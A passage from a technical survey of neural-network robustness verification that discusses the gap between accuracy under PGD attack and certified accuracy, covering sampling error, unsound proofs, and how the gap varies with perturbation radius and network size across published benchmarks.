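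A more serious conflict would arise if one paper's proved figure exceeded another's attack figure. On the small MNIST network, for example, a semidefinite verifier proved 53%, just below PGD's 54%. If a later attack left fewer than 53% of the images correctly classified, either a proof would be wrong or the two tests would differ in the network, the images or the pixel scaling. The network is the first thing to check, because a label such as "MLP" or "CNN-A" describes an architecture, and researchers who retrain it get different weights, with a different R.

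### What 200 images can show

With 200 test images, each image accounts for half a percentage point. A result such as "BICCOS left 21 of these 200 images unresolved" has no sampling error as a description of those images, but using it to estimate the gap over all images of the same kind introduces some.

Since the gap is the share of unresolved images, its standard error is that of any proportion. For a gap g measured on n randomly chosen images,

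standard error = √(g(1 − g)/n)

With a measured gap of g = 0.105 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.105 × 0.895/200) = 0.0217, or about 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from roughly 7 to 15.5 points, so its upper end is about twice its lower end.

The formula works only if A and V come from the same images. On CNN-B-Adv, the standard error is 3.4 points for A and 3.5 for V. If A and V came from separate samples, these errors would combine to about 4.9 points, more than double the error with a single sample. Using the same images cancels much of the error, because an unusually easy sample raises both figures.

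A measured gap of zero is also uncertain, even though the formula gives a standard error of zero. The simplest version of BICCOS resolved all 200 MNIST digits in its sample. If it couldn't resolve 1.5% of all digits, a sample of 200 would still include none of those digits about 5% of the time. The true gap could therefore easily be one percentage point.

Comparing two verifiers requires a different calculation, because only the images on which they disagree matter. In 2024, BICCOS proved 109 images robust on CNN-B-Adv and GCP-CROWN proved 98. If BICCOS proved everything that GCP-CROWN did plus 11 more, two equally good verifiers would produce a split this lopsided only about 0.1% of the time. But if BICCOS alone proved 30 images and GCP-CROWN alone proved 19, the chance would be about 15%. Both cases give the same totals, so distinguishing them requires the result for each image.

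By this standard, the 2025 improvement on the seven networks is very weak evidence of a better verifier. Adding clipping to BICCOS verified one more image on each of CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 and CNN-B-Adv, two more on CNN-B-Adv-4, and no more on the other four networks. The evidence for clipping is stronger on the two large benchmarks, where it raised the number of BICCOS proofs from 121 to 131 and from 138 to 144.

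Larger samples would help, but they take time. Measuring a 10.5-point gap to within one point, at 95% confidence, takes about 3,600 images. On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS's 109 proofs took about 1,900 seconds, and the 21 unresolved images would take 4,200 seconds if each ran to the limit. More than two thirds of the time would then go to images that yield no result. At the same rate, 3,600 images would take about 31 hours for one network and one verifier. That is practical for a final result, but not for every experiment along the way.

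Testing more images does not reduce the variation that comes from training. Training starts from random weights and usually shuffles the data, so two runs of the same recipe can produce networks with different values of A, V and the gap. Each of the seven networks comes from a single training run, so the series cannot be used to estimate how much the gap varies between runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, one network tested on 200 images would estimate the recipe's average gap with a standard error of about 3 points, and testing it on unlimited images would only reduce that error to 2. The gap is smaller on CNN-B-Adv-4 than on CNN-B-Adv, but showing that the larger training radius generally reduces the gap would require training several networks at each radius.

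### How a wrong proof shrinks the gap

All these calculations assume that the proofs are valid. Each false proof from an unsound verifier raises V and narrows the gap.

In the earlier example, A = 45%, V = 35% and R = 41%, and 8 of the 20 unresolved images have an adversarial example that the attack missed. If a bug made the verifier declare all 20 robust, V would rise to 45%, the gap would fall from 10 points to zero, and anyone reading the results would conclude that R is exactly 45%. The published figures would not reveal the mistake, because the attack failed on the same 8 images.

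The bug can go unnoticed because a verifier may run an attack first and stop as soon as it succeeds. The faulty code then never processes the images that the attack breaks, which are the ones where a false proof would be easy to spot. Ordinary test images are therefore bad at exposing unsound proofs. A better test uses a network with a planted adversarial example that is known to the testers but hard for attacks to find. Any proof that the original image is robust must then be wrong. A verifier that passes this test may still have bugs that the planted examples don't trigger.

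Unsound results occur in practice. Zhou and colleagues leave some entries blank in their comparison of verifiers. One reason they give is that a tool had reported some problems as safe even though counterexamples exist.

Combining two methods that are each sound can also introduce a bug. GCP-CROWN's cuts contain the units' on/off indicators, and branch and bound fixes some of these indicators at 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues point out that the original GCP-CROWN formulas do not account for fixed indicators and could give incorrect results. They derived and proved a corrected formula before adding their own cuts.

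Stopping an optimiser early is another risk. A verifier often gives it only a few steps to improve a bound, and the unfinished answer must still be a valid bound. α-CROWN's unfinished answers always are, but some general solvers do not guarantee this. Zhou and colleagues tested PDLP, a linear-programming solver from Google, on the small problems that arise in clipping. It failed to return a valid bound in 81% of calls when stopped after one step, and in 38% when stopped after 20. A verifier that used these unfinished answers could produce false proofs, while discarding them would keep it sound but let it prove less.

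Computer arithmetic can make a proof wrong even if the mathematics is right. Proofs usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart, while doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Rounding can affect the bounds a verifier calculates. It can also make the network behave differently after deployment, if another chip or program adds numbers in a different order.

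The effect of rounding errors depends on the margin the verifier proves. Ordinary rounding errors are unlikely to change the answer if the proved worst-case margin is 0.2, but a margin of 0.0000001 gives little protection. Engineers often compress a network by storing its weights with fewer bits to make it faster. This is a bigger change than ordinary rounding error and produces a different network. A proof for the original network does not apply to the compressed one unless it also covers the changes in the weights.

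### What a paper has to report

Two gaps are comparable only if the reader can tell what differed between the tests. A paper therefore needs to give:

- The file with the network's weights, the numerical precision used, and the index of every test image. If the claim is about a training method, it also needs the number of separately trained networks and the spread of their results.
- The norm, the radius, the pixel scale on which the radius is measured, and whether perturbed pixels must stay within the valid brightness range.
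- The attack, with its loss, steps and restarts, and whether A also excludes images for which the verifier found an adversarial example.
- The verifier's version and all its settings. If an automatic mode chose some of them, the paper should list what it chose for each network.
- The time limit, whether it applies to an image or to a single wrong class, and the processor, graphics processor and memory.
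- The result for each image (broken, proved or unresolved), with the solving time and the proved margin. From these, anyone can work out V at a shorter limit, compare two verifiers image by image and check whether one paper's proofs contradict another's attacks.

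## How the gap changes with the perturbation radius

The gap varies with the radius, so a measurement at one radius gives only one point on a curve. At radius zero, the perturbation ball contains only the original image, which one run of the network can check, so A and V both equal the ordinary accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every ball with a largest-change radius of 0.5 contains the same uniform grey image. The network gives that image only one label, so it can be robust on at most one class, or about 10% of a test set with ten equal classes. At radius 1, every ball contains every possible image, so R is zero unless the network gives all images the same label. The gap therefore starts at zero, rises, and then falls to zero or near it if the attack works.

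### Why the gap rises and then falls

An image is unresolved when the perturbation radius ε lies between p, the largest radius at which the verifier can prove robustness, and a, the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. Suppose five images have (p, a) values of (0.01, 0.03), (0.02, 0.05), (0.03, 0.06), (0.04, 0.09) and (0.05, 0.12).

| Radius | A | V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
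| 0.025 | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| 0.045 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 0.07 | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 0.13 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Beyond a radius of 0.05, the verifier certifies no images, and the gap narrows only because the attack succeeds on more images. A small gap at a large radius can therefore result from the network's lack of robustness rather than from an effective verifier.

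The average gap in radius can be calculated from the whole curve, but not from any single point on it. Each image adds to the gap over a range of radii of length a − p, so the area under the curve equals the average of a − p, which is 0.04 here.

### Why bounds loosen faster than the radius grows

Suppose a unit receives the value c > 0 for the original image, and anything from c − w to c + w over the ball. If w is at most c, the unit is always on and needs no relaxation. Once w exceeds c, the triangle relaxation overestimates the unit's output by up to

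(w² − c²)/(2w)

For c = 1, this is 0 at w = 1, 0.42 at w = 1.5, 0.75 at w = 2 and 1.33 at w = 3. In the first layer, w is proportional to ε. In later layers, w also includes the overestimates from earlier layers, so doubling ε can more than double w. A larger radius therefore makes more units unstable and each relaxation looser. It also increases the work for branch and bound. If the number of unstable units rises from 20 to 40, the maximum number of cases rises from about a million to about a trillion.

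*E-Globe* gives measurements for ten MNIST images at two largest-change radii. The table shows how far each method's lower bound was, on average, from the true worst-case margin. (CROWN-IBP is a cheaper version of CROWN that uses interval bounds for the hidden units.)

| Method | Error at 0.01 | Error at 0.1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 2.57 | 68.01 | 26-fold |
| CROWN | 0.472 | 42.73 | 91-fold |
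| α-CROWN | 0.467 | 35.53 | 76-fold |

As the radius grew tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, α-CROWN's average error rose from about 7% of the size of the true margin to five times the margin. A proof fails whenever the error is larger than the margin, so the errors at 0.01 would rarely prevent one. This growth in error shows why V can fall sharply over a fairly short range of radii, but the figures are errors in margin on ten images and do not give an accuracy gap.

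The upper bound loosened too. The error of the slower optimiser in *E-Globe* rose from 0.0004 to 0.43. At a radius of 0.1, the exact solver took an average of 161 seconds per image to compute the true margin.

Chiu and colleagues plotted the average certified margin and the average PGD margin over a wide range of Euclidean radii for one small MNIST network and two CIFAR-10 networks. On all three, α-CROWN's curve fell further below PGD's as the radius grew, and it fell fastest on the largest network. SDP-CROWN's curve stayed much closer to PGD's. On the MNIST network, the best triangle relaxation was only slightly better than α-CROWN. Part of the cause is the constant term of the linear bounds, which dropped sharply as the radius grew for α-CROWN on the two CIFAR-10 networks but not for SDP-CROWN.

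The average certified margin can reach zero at a different radius from the one at which half the images lose their proofs. If nine images have a certified margin of 0.2 and the tenth has −3, the average is negative even though nine of the ten proofs succeed.

### The same network at several radii

Dathathri and colleagues plotted certified shares against the radius for one network, a variational autoencoder's decoder, which turns a short numerical code into a picture of a digit. They tried to prove that no small change to the code moves the picture too far from the original digit. They measured the radius in standard deviations of the code and tested 100 digits.

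SDP-FO's certified share stayed close to PGD's upper bound up to a radius of about 0.1. Interval propagation certified half the digits at a radius of about 0.01, while SDP-FO still certified half at about 0.5, a radius fifty times larger. The two methods would look equally good at a small enough radius, and both would certify nothing at a large enough one, so the difference between them shows up only at radii in between.

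Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, tested eight networks at three radii each. In a binarised network, units output only 0 or 1, and here the weights are −1, 0 or 1. Robustness can then be written as a logical formula over yes-or-no variables, which a specialised solver can check exactly, usually in milliseconds and with no rounding error. The solver reached its 120-second limit on at most one image in 10,000, so V nearly equals R, and almost all of the gap comes from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

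| Network | Training radius | Gap at 0.1 (MNIST) or 2/255 (CIFAR-10) | Gap at 0.2 or 5/255 | Gap at 0.3 or 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 4.2 points | 19.7 points | 45.2 points |
| MNIST, large | 0.1 | 3.8 | 17.2 | 46.8 |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 14.3 |
| MNIST, large | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 2/255 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 2/255 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
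| CIFAR-10, small | 8/255 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 8/255 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The gap rises and then falls only for the two CIFAR-10 networks trained at 2/255. For the others, it had probably not yet peaked at the largest radius tested.

PGD's misses also grow with the radius on the networks of Tjeng and colleagues, but the misses on the binarised networks in the table are far larger. Binarised networks round each pixel to a coarse scale and their units jump from 0 to 1. This masks their gradients, so PGD has to use the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The table therefore shows how the gap behaves when the attack is weak, and its numbers should not be applied to ReLU networks.

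At every test radius, the gap was smaller on the network trained for the larger radius, mainly because fewer images were vulnerable. On the small MNIST networks at a test radius of 0.3, training at 0.3 instead of 0.1 cut the correctly classified but vulnerable digits from 72% to 28% of the test set. The share of those digits that PGD missed fell much less, from 63% to 51%.

The attack sometimes ranked the networks in the wrong order. At a test radius of 0.1, the small MNIST network trained at 0.1 had higher accuracy under PGD than the one trained at 0.3 (93.5% against 91.7%), but its exact robust accuracy was lower (89.3% against 90.2%). The order reversed in this way at the smallest radius for three of the four pairs of networks. Jia and Rinard report a single run for each network, so a difference of one point could be due to chance in training.

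In their tests, how much a larger radius slowed the solver also depended on the network. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.3 made the solver about 180 times slower on the small MNIST network trained at 0.1, but only 1.5 times slower on the one trained at 0.3.

### What a fall in certified accuracy means

On the small CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255, certified accuracy fell from 26.1% at a radius of 2/255 to 2.4% at 8/255. The solver settled every image, so the fall was due to the network being less robust at the larger radius, not to verifier failure.

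An incomplete verifier can produce an equally steep fall by failing to certify robust inputs. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) verify networks whose input is a graph, such as the stations and lines of a power grid. Each layer combines information from neighbouring nodes, so a disturbance at one station can affect the prediction for another. Their tool computes this step exactly but relaxes every unstable ReLU unit. As the disturbances grow, its certified share can fall because the network becomes vulnerable, the relaxations loosen, or both.

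A second sound verifier can help explain why the first failed to prove robustness. Tumlin and colleagues report that their tool still produces proofs at perturbation sizes where CORA, an earlier tool, fails. When their tool proves robustness for an input and CORA does not, CORA's failure reflects its own limits rather than a vulnerability in the network. For inputs that neither tool proves robust, an attack or an exact method is needed to determine whether the network is vulnerable or the verifiers are too limited.

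### Networks trained for the radius at which they are tested

Most published comparisons between radii also compare different networks, because researchers usually train a separate network for each radius. The next table shows SDP-FO's results on three such pairs. Its last column gives the share of images that the attack failed to break but SDP-FO could not certify.

| Network | Radius | A | V | Gap | Survivors without a proof |
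|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 7.4 points | 8% |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 0.3 | 80.0% | 43.4% | 36.6 points | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 2/255 | 53.8% | 39.6% | 14.2 points | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 8/255 | 30.6% | 18.0% | 12.6 points | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 13.4 points | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 8/255 | 26.4% | 9.0% | 17.4 points | 66% |

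On CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, the gap narrowed slightly at the larger radius because far fewer images survived the attack, even though a larger share of the survivors went without a proof. That share, shown in the last column, rose for all three pairs, so it is a better guide than the gap to how much harder the proofs became. It still includes both images for which the attack missed an adversarial example and robust images that the verifier failed to prove.

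The CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv comparison is doubtful for another reason. Dathathri and colleagues report the same certified accuracies at 2/255 for that network as for CNN-A-Mix, 39.6% with SDP-FO and 5.8% with the linear program. This seems more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence.

### How verifiers change rank

Comparing two verifiers at one radius may not show which is better at another. A simple example has one network with 100 inputs and two images. The network's margin is 11 − max(0, x₁) − … − max(0, x₁₀₀). Every input is −0.5 in the first image and −1.5 in the second, and the perturbations lie in a Euclidean ball.

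One verifier uses a Lipschitz bound. It multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, which gives 10 here, and subtracts 10ε from the margin of the original image. The other verifier uses the triangle relaxation over the enclosing box. Its bound is exactly 11 until the units become unstable, at ε = 0.5 for the first image and 1.5 for the second, and then falls by 55 per unit of ε.

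| | Lipschitz bound | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| First image, provable up to | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Second image, provable up to | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| V at radius 1.0 | 100% | 50% |
| V at radius 1.5 | 0% | 50% |

Both images are robust at both radii. The Lipschitz method leaves no gap at radius 1.0 and a gap of 100 percentage points at 1.5, while the triangle method leaves a gap of 50 points at both. Neither method is better overall, because each can prove a larger radius than the other on one of the images.

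Published results also contain a reversal, although it is less clean. Jia and Rinard compare their large binarised MNIST networks with ReLU networks of the same architecture that Kai Xiao and colleagues trained and verified. The ReLU network had higher certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 (95.6% against 91.7%), but the binarised network had higher certified accuracy at 0.3 (77.6% against 59.6%).

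The networks and verifiers both differ, and Xiao's group tested only the first 1,000 images. Their verifier timed out on 24.1% of them at radius 0.3. If all of these were robust, the ReLU network's true figure would be 83.7%, still ahead. The reversal may therefore reflect only how long each verifier takes.

### How the choice of radius affects apparent progress

Those ReLU networks also show how much a benchmark's radius can affect the impression it gives. At 0.1, the large network's attack accuracy was 96.6%, about one point above its certified accuracy, so a benchmark at that radius would suggest that verification was nearly finished. At 0.3 the difference was about 34 points, and progress would seem to have stalled. (The attack accuracies appear to come from the full test set, so these differences are approximate.)

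A wide gap at a large radius can also come mostly from a weak attack. On the small ReLU network at radius 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 92.05% and certified accuracy was 80.68%, a gap of 11.37 points. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.02% of the images and settled the rest, so at least 10.35 points of the gap were adversarial examples that PGD missed. A better attack could therefore close most of the gap, while a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.02 points.

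A benchmark can also look nearly solved because its radius is too large. On the small binarised CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255, the gap fell from 10.6 points at 5/255 to 6.9 at 8/255, but the share of attack-surviving inputs with no robustness proof rose from 56% to 74%. Reporting attack-measured and certified accuracy at several radii, rather than only the gap, would reveal this.

### Critical radii and robustness distributions

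Instead of fixing ε in advance, a researcher can bracket each image's critical radius, the point at which it stops being robust, and narrow the bracket step by step:

1. Run an attack to find an adversarial example, and use its distance from the image as the upper end. The lower end starts at zero.
2. Run a verifier at the midpoint.
3. If it proves robustness, raise the lower end to the midpoint. If it finds an adversarial example, lower the upper end to that example's distance.
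4. Repeat until the bracket is narrow enough or the verifier runs out of time.

A timeout leaves a wide bracket, but its width still shows how uncertain the critical radius is. The image also counts towards A and V at every radius, so the results don't depend on a single radius that might favour one verifier.

In *A Preliminary Study of Critical Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Annelot Bosman, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn (2023) call the spread of critical radii over a set of images a robustness distribution. For most of the networks they examined, this distribution was consistent with a log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the radii followed a bell curve. Two numbers then describe the whole curve of robustness against radius. For example, if the median is 0.05 and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two, about 84% of the correctly classified images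 are robust at 0.025, 50% at 0.05 and 16% at 0.1. A good fit in the middle is weak evidence about the extremes, where few images are available to test it. If many searches end in timeouts, a curve fitted to the proved radii describes V instead of R.

Exact results at three radii give a rough distribution of critical radii. On the small binarised MNIST network trained at 0.1, 8% of the test digits had a critical radius below 0.1, 23% between 0.1 and 0.2, 41% between 0.2 and 0.3, and 25% above 0.3. The network misclassified the rest without any attack. The median was therefore between 0.2 and 0.3. Using PGD alone would have put the median above 0.3, since 71% of the digits survived its attack at that radius.

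The main drawback is computing time. Testing each midpoint halves the bracket, so narrowing it from 0.1 to 0.001 takes seven runs of the verifier. With 200 images and a limit of 200 seconds per run, that is up to 78 hours, compared with 11 hours for a single radius. The later runs also tend to be the slowest, because the worst-case margin is almost zero near the critical radius and the verifier needs a nearly exact bound to decide whether the image is robust. For the small binarised MNIST networks, which take about 0.016 seconds per image, seven runs on all 10,000 digits would take about 20 minutes. The search is impractical for a verifier like SDP-FO, which can need hours for a single image at a single radius.

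With a fixed amount of computation, seven runs per image also mean testing only a seventh as many images, which makes the standard error of any accuracy figure about 2.6 times as large. Testing all the images at three or four well-spaced radii is a compromise that takes less computation. It gives wider brackets but is enough to show whether the gap is still rising or already falling.

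## How the gap changes with model size and architecture

In most published tests, verifiers prove less on larger networks. A larger network may have wider layers, more layers, more inputs or more parameters. These differences affect proofs in different ways, and most published comparisons change several at once.

### Width, depth, input dimension and parameter count

More units become unstable when allowed perturbations can move their incoming values further in either direction.

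How input dimension affects w depends on the norm. Suppose a first-layer unit reads d inputs with weights of size 1/√d, a common scale that keeps the unit's value from growing with d. Under the Euclidean norm, w = ε regardless of d. Under the largest-change norm, all the inputs can move by ε at once, so w = ε√d, which roughly doubles from the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A unit in a convolutional layer reads only a small patch of the image, so a larger image adds more units without widening the range of each one.

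A wider network has more units that may be unstable, and their relaxation errors add up. Suppose each of the n units in the last hidden layer can take any input from −1 to 1 and contributes to the margin with weight −1/√n. The triangle relaxation can overestimate each unit's output by up to 0.5, which lowers the bound on the margin by up to 0.5√n, or 5 for 100 units and 50 for 10,000.

These errors compound with depth, because each layer's ranges are computed from the previous layer's. If every layer made the ranges 1.5 times too wide, they would be 3.4 times too wide after three layers and 11.4 times after six.

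Parameter count has no direct effect on how much a verifier has to relax, and is a poor guide to it. In ConvLarge, a network for MNIST digits, the first layer is convolutional, so it has only 320 parameters but 25,088 units, more than half of all the hidden units. A later layer has 1.6 million parameters, 81% of the total, but only 512 units.

### Two MNIST networks at one radius

Chiu and colleagues tested ConvLarge and a smaller network, ConvSmall, on the same 200 digits at a Euclidean radius of 0.3. The branch-and-bound verifiers in this table, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, had 300 seconds per image.

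| | ConvSmall | ConvLarge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3 | 6 |
| Hidden units | 4,804 | 48,064 |
| Parameters | 166,406 | 1,976,162 |
| Attack accuracy A | 84.5% | 84% |
| V, β-CROWN | 16% | 0% |
| V, GCP-CROWN | 19.5% | 0% |
| V, Lipschitz bound | 77.5% | 77% |
| V, SDP-CROWN | 81.5% | 79.5% |

On the larger network, the gap grows from 68.5 to 84 points with β-CROWN and from 3 to 4.5 with SDP-CROWN, and stays at 7 with the Lipschitz bound. Certified accuracy falls by only two points, or four images, with SDP-CROWN and by a single image with the Lipschitz bound. Someone who saw only the β-CROWN results would wrongly conclude that the larger network is far too hard to verify.

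β-CROWN's 84-point gap on ConvLarge comes almost entirely from robust digits that it failed to verify. SDP-CROWN proves that at least 79.5% of the digits are robust, and these account for at least 79.5 of the 84 points.

Network size has little effect on SDP-CROWN and the Lipschitz bound because of how Chiu and colleagues trained the networks. They penalised how much each network could stretch the distance between two inputs, aiming for a factor of at most 1. If a network meets that target, moving the image by 0.3 can lower its margin by at most √2 × 0.3, or about 0.42, however many layers or units the network has. SDP-CROWN also uses these stretch factors to limit how far each layer's values can move, whereas β-CROWN's boxes become looser as layers and units are added. In networks trained without the penalty, the stretch factors could multiply to a large number, and SDP-CROWN and the Lipschitz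 bound could fail too.

The measured effect of size therefore depends on both the verifier and the network, and partly on the time limit. β-CROWN reached the limit on essentially every ConvLarge digit, while SDP-CROWN's average time rose from 12 to 88 seconds, about sevenfold for ten times as many units.

The best kind of verifier can also change with network size. In the survey by Li and colleagues, complete verifiers did best on the smallest networks but were too slow on larger ones. There, linear relaxations usually proved the most robustness, though still far less than the upper bound from the attack.

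### Comparisons that come closer to changing one thing

ConvLarge has twice as many hidden layers as ConvSmall, a first layer eight times as wide and twelve times the parameters, so the pair cannot separate these causes. Five of Chiu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks allow somewhat closer comparisons, because all of them have the same inputs and the same Euclidean radius of 24/255. (CNN-A and CNN-B have the architectures of the 2020 networks but different weights, since Chiu and colleagues retrained them.)

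| Network | Hidden layers | Parameters | A | Gap with β-CROWN | Gap with SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvDeep | 5 | 54,902 | 50.5% | 20 points | 4.5 points |
| CNN-C | 4 | 85,218 | 47% | 11.5 points | 4.5 points |
| ConvSmall | 3 | 125,318 | 52.5% | 35 points | 9 points |
| CNN-A | 3 | 214,918 | 55.5% | 35.5 points | 6.5 points |
| CNN-B | 3 | 2,118,856 | 59.5% | 56.5 points | 10 points |

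Comparing ConvSmall with CNN-A comes closest to testing width alone. The two networks have the same number of layers and the same filters, and differ only in that CNN-A's convolutional layers add a border of zeros around their inputs. The border gives CNN-A 29% more hidden units and 72% more parameters, nearly all of them in one fully connected layer. β-CROWN's gap is almost the same on both networks, while SDP-CROWN's is 2.5 points smaller on CNN-A. That difference amounts to five images, and each network comes from a single training run, so it could easily be chance.

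CNN-B has the same depth as CNN-A but many more filters and at least twice as many hidden units. From CNN-A to CNN-B, β-CROWN's gap grows by 21 points and SDP-CROWN's by 3.5. This is better evidence that width increases β-CROWN's gap, although CNN-B's first-layer filters are also slightly larger.

The closest thing to a test of depth is the comparison between ConvDeep and CNN-A. ConvDeep has two more hidden layers and about 8% more hidden units, yet its gaps are smaller with both verifiers. It also has a quarter of the parameters and classifies 53% of images correctly without an attack, against 62% for CNN-A. So depth did not cause the smaller gaps, but any widening effect it had here was too weak to outweigh the other differences.

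No pair in the set isolates input dimension. Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 doesn't isolate it either, because CIFAR-10's photographs are also harder to classify. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) found that one kind of certified training worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. They suspect the larger input is the cause, but acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of input size from that of image difficulty. They suggest testing on Fashion-MNIST, whose clothing images have 784 pixels like MNIST's digits, or varying the number of inputs while keeping the images equally complex.

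### Growth on random and trained networks

Theory can vary width and input dimension separately. Take Raghunathan and colleagues' random networks, with m hidden units and d inputs that each range from −1 to 1. Dividing their linear-programming bound, md/2, by their semidefinite one, a constant times m√d + d√m, shows that the linear bound is larger by a factor of at least a constant times

1/(1/√d + 1/√m)

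Leaving out the constant, this is 5 for a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units. Increasing the hidden units to 10,000 raises it only to 9.1, and it cannot exceed 10 at any width. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, it is 50. The square-root growth that people usually quote from Raghunathan and colleagues therefore requires both inputs and hidden units to increase, because the smaller number limits the result.

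In this setting, the semidefinite bound stays within a constant factor of the true maximum at every size, because some inputs produce outputs that grow as fast as the bound. A typical input of −1s and 1s gives a total output of about 0.4m√d, and choosing each coordinate's sign to match the sum of its weights gives at least about 0.8d√m. The linear bound becomes looser without limit.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, measured how the gap grows with network size. Their networks had d inputs and hidden layers of 3d units, so width and input dimension grew together. Some networks were random, and others were trained to distinguish points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. For each network, they measured the gap in output score rather than accuracy, by computing an upper bound on the output over the whole region within radius 1 and subtracting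 the highest output that PGD found there.

The gap was about ten times as large with α-CROWN as with a semidefinite relaxation in almost every case. Both gaps grew roughly as a power of d. The semidefinite gap hardly grew under the Euclidean norm, and grew more slowly than d under the ℓ∞ norm. Both gaps were much wider on trained networks than on random ones, so a theorem about random weights may underestimate the gap for networks that people use.

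Soletskyi and Dalrymple also proved a version of the square-root result in which the weights shrink as the layers grow, as they usually do when training starts. Under the largest-change norm, the semidefinite bound grows no faster than ε√d, while the linear programming and α-CROWN bounds grow at least as fast as εd. The result for linear methods covers a single hidden layer, and Soletskyi and Dalrymple expect deeper networks to be worse.

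Polynomial growth in the gap can still mean exponential growth in the time needed to close it. They trained networks with two hidden layers under the constraint that a semidefinite proof of safety must exist, then timed two ways of verifying the finished networks:

| Inputs | Hidden units | α,β-CROWN | Semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 7 | 42 | 14.3 s | 0.6 s |
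| 8 | 48 | 106 s | 3 s |
| 9 | 54 | 508 s | 2.4 s |
| 10 | 60 | 7,484 s | 2.4 s |

From 7 inputs to 10, α,β-CROWN's running time rises about eightfold with each added input. No α,β-CROWN time is reported for larger networks, but the semidefinite program took 163 seconds on a network with 40 inputs and 240 hidden units. The way the networks were trained favours the semidefinite program, because it produces networks that the program can verify.

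α,β-CROWN took over two hours to verify a network with 60 hidden units here, while tools from the same family often verify an image on networks with thousands of units in seconds. The small network took longer because the region to verify was a ball covering everything within the inner sphere, which doesn't leave most units stable as a small ball around a photograph does. Network size is therefore a poor predictor of how hard verification will be unless the size of the region is also known.

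### Large networks in the verification competition

VNN-COMP includes much larger networks than these. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the number of parameters in each benchmark and the number of inputs that can vary:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Classifying photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
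| CIFAR-100 | Classifying photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | Generating road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| TLL | Specially structured test networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

Some of the networks with the most parameters have very few inputs. If a network has five inputs, a verifier can halve the range of each input and get 32 smaller regions, each with tighter bounds. For a network with 3,072 inputs, the same step would produce 2^3,072 regions. A proof on a cGAN with 68 million parameters but few inputs is therefore little evidence that verifiers can handle image classifiers of the same size.

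Results on VGGNet16, the largest image classifier, also need careful interpretation. Its verification problems range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. If only one value can vary, the perturbation ball is a line segment, and the change directly affects only the few first-layer units whose filters cover that pixel. Solving such a problem requires handling a network of 138 million parameters, but the result is little evidence of robustness to changes across the whole image.

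For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compared several verifiers in 2024:

| | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on provable problems | 168 | 157 |
| Proved by PyRAT | 67 | 48 |
| Proved by β-CROWN | 119 | 135 |
| Proved by BICCOS | 125 | 140 |
| Share unproved by PyRAT | 60% | 69% |
| Share unproved by BICCOS | 26% | 11% |

PyRAT left a larger share unproved on TinyImageNet, whose images have three times as many values, but BICCOS left a larger share unproved on CIFAR-100. As with the MNIST pair, which network is harder depends on the verifier. (PyRAT's results come from the competition's own machines, but different hardware would have to affect the two benchmarks very differently to produce this reversal.)

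Sources disagree about the size of these networks. Zhou and colleagues give 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, while the 2024 and 2025 competition reports both give no more than 3.8 million. The 14.4 may be a file size in megabytes, since 3.6 million parameters at four bytes each take up that much space, but this doesn't explain the 31.6. On a plot of verified share against parameter count, the larger figures would place these results four to eight times further along the axis.

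### How benchmark selection hides the effect of size

Each benchmark's proposers choose its networks, images, radii and time limits, so the competition's problems are not a random sample of a test set. A benchmark's time limits can add up to at most six hours, so one with 200 problems can allow at most 108 seconds per problem on average.

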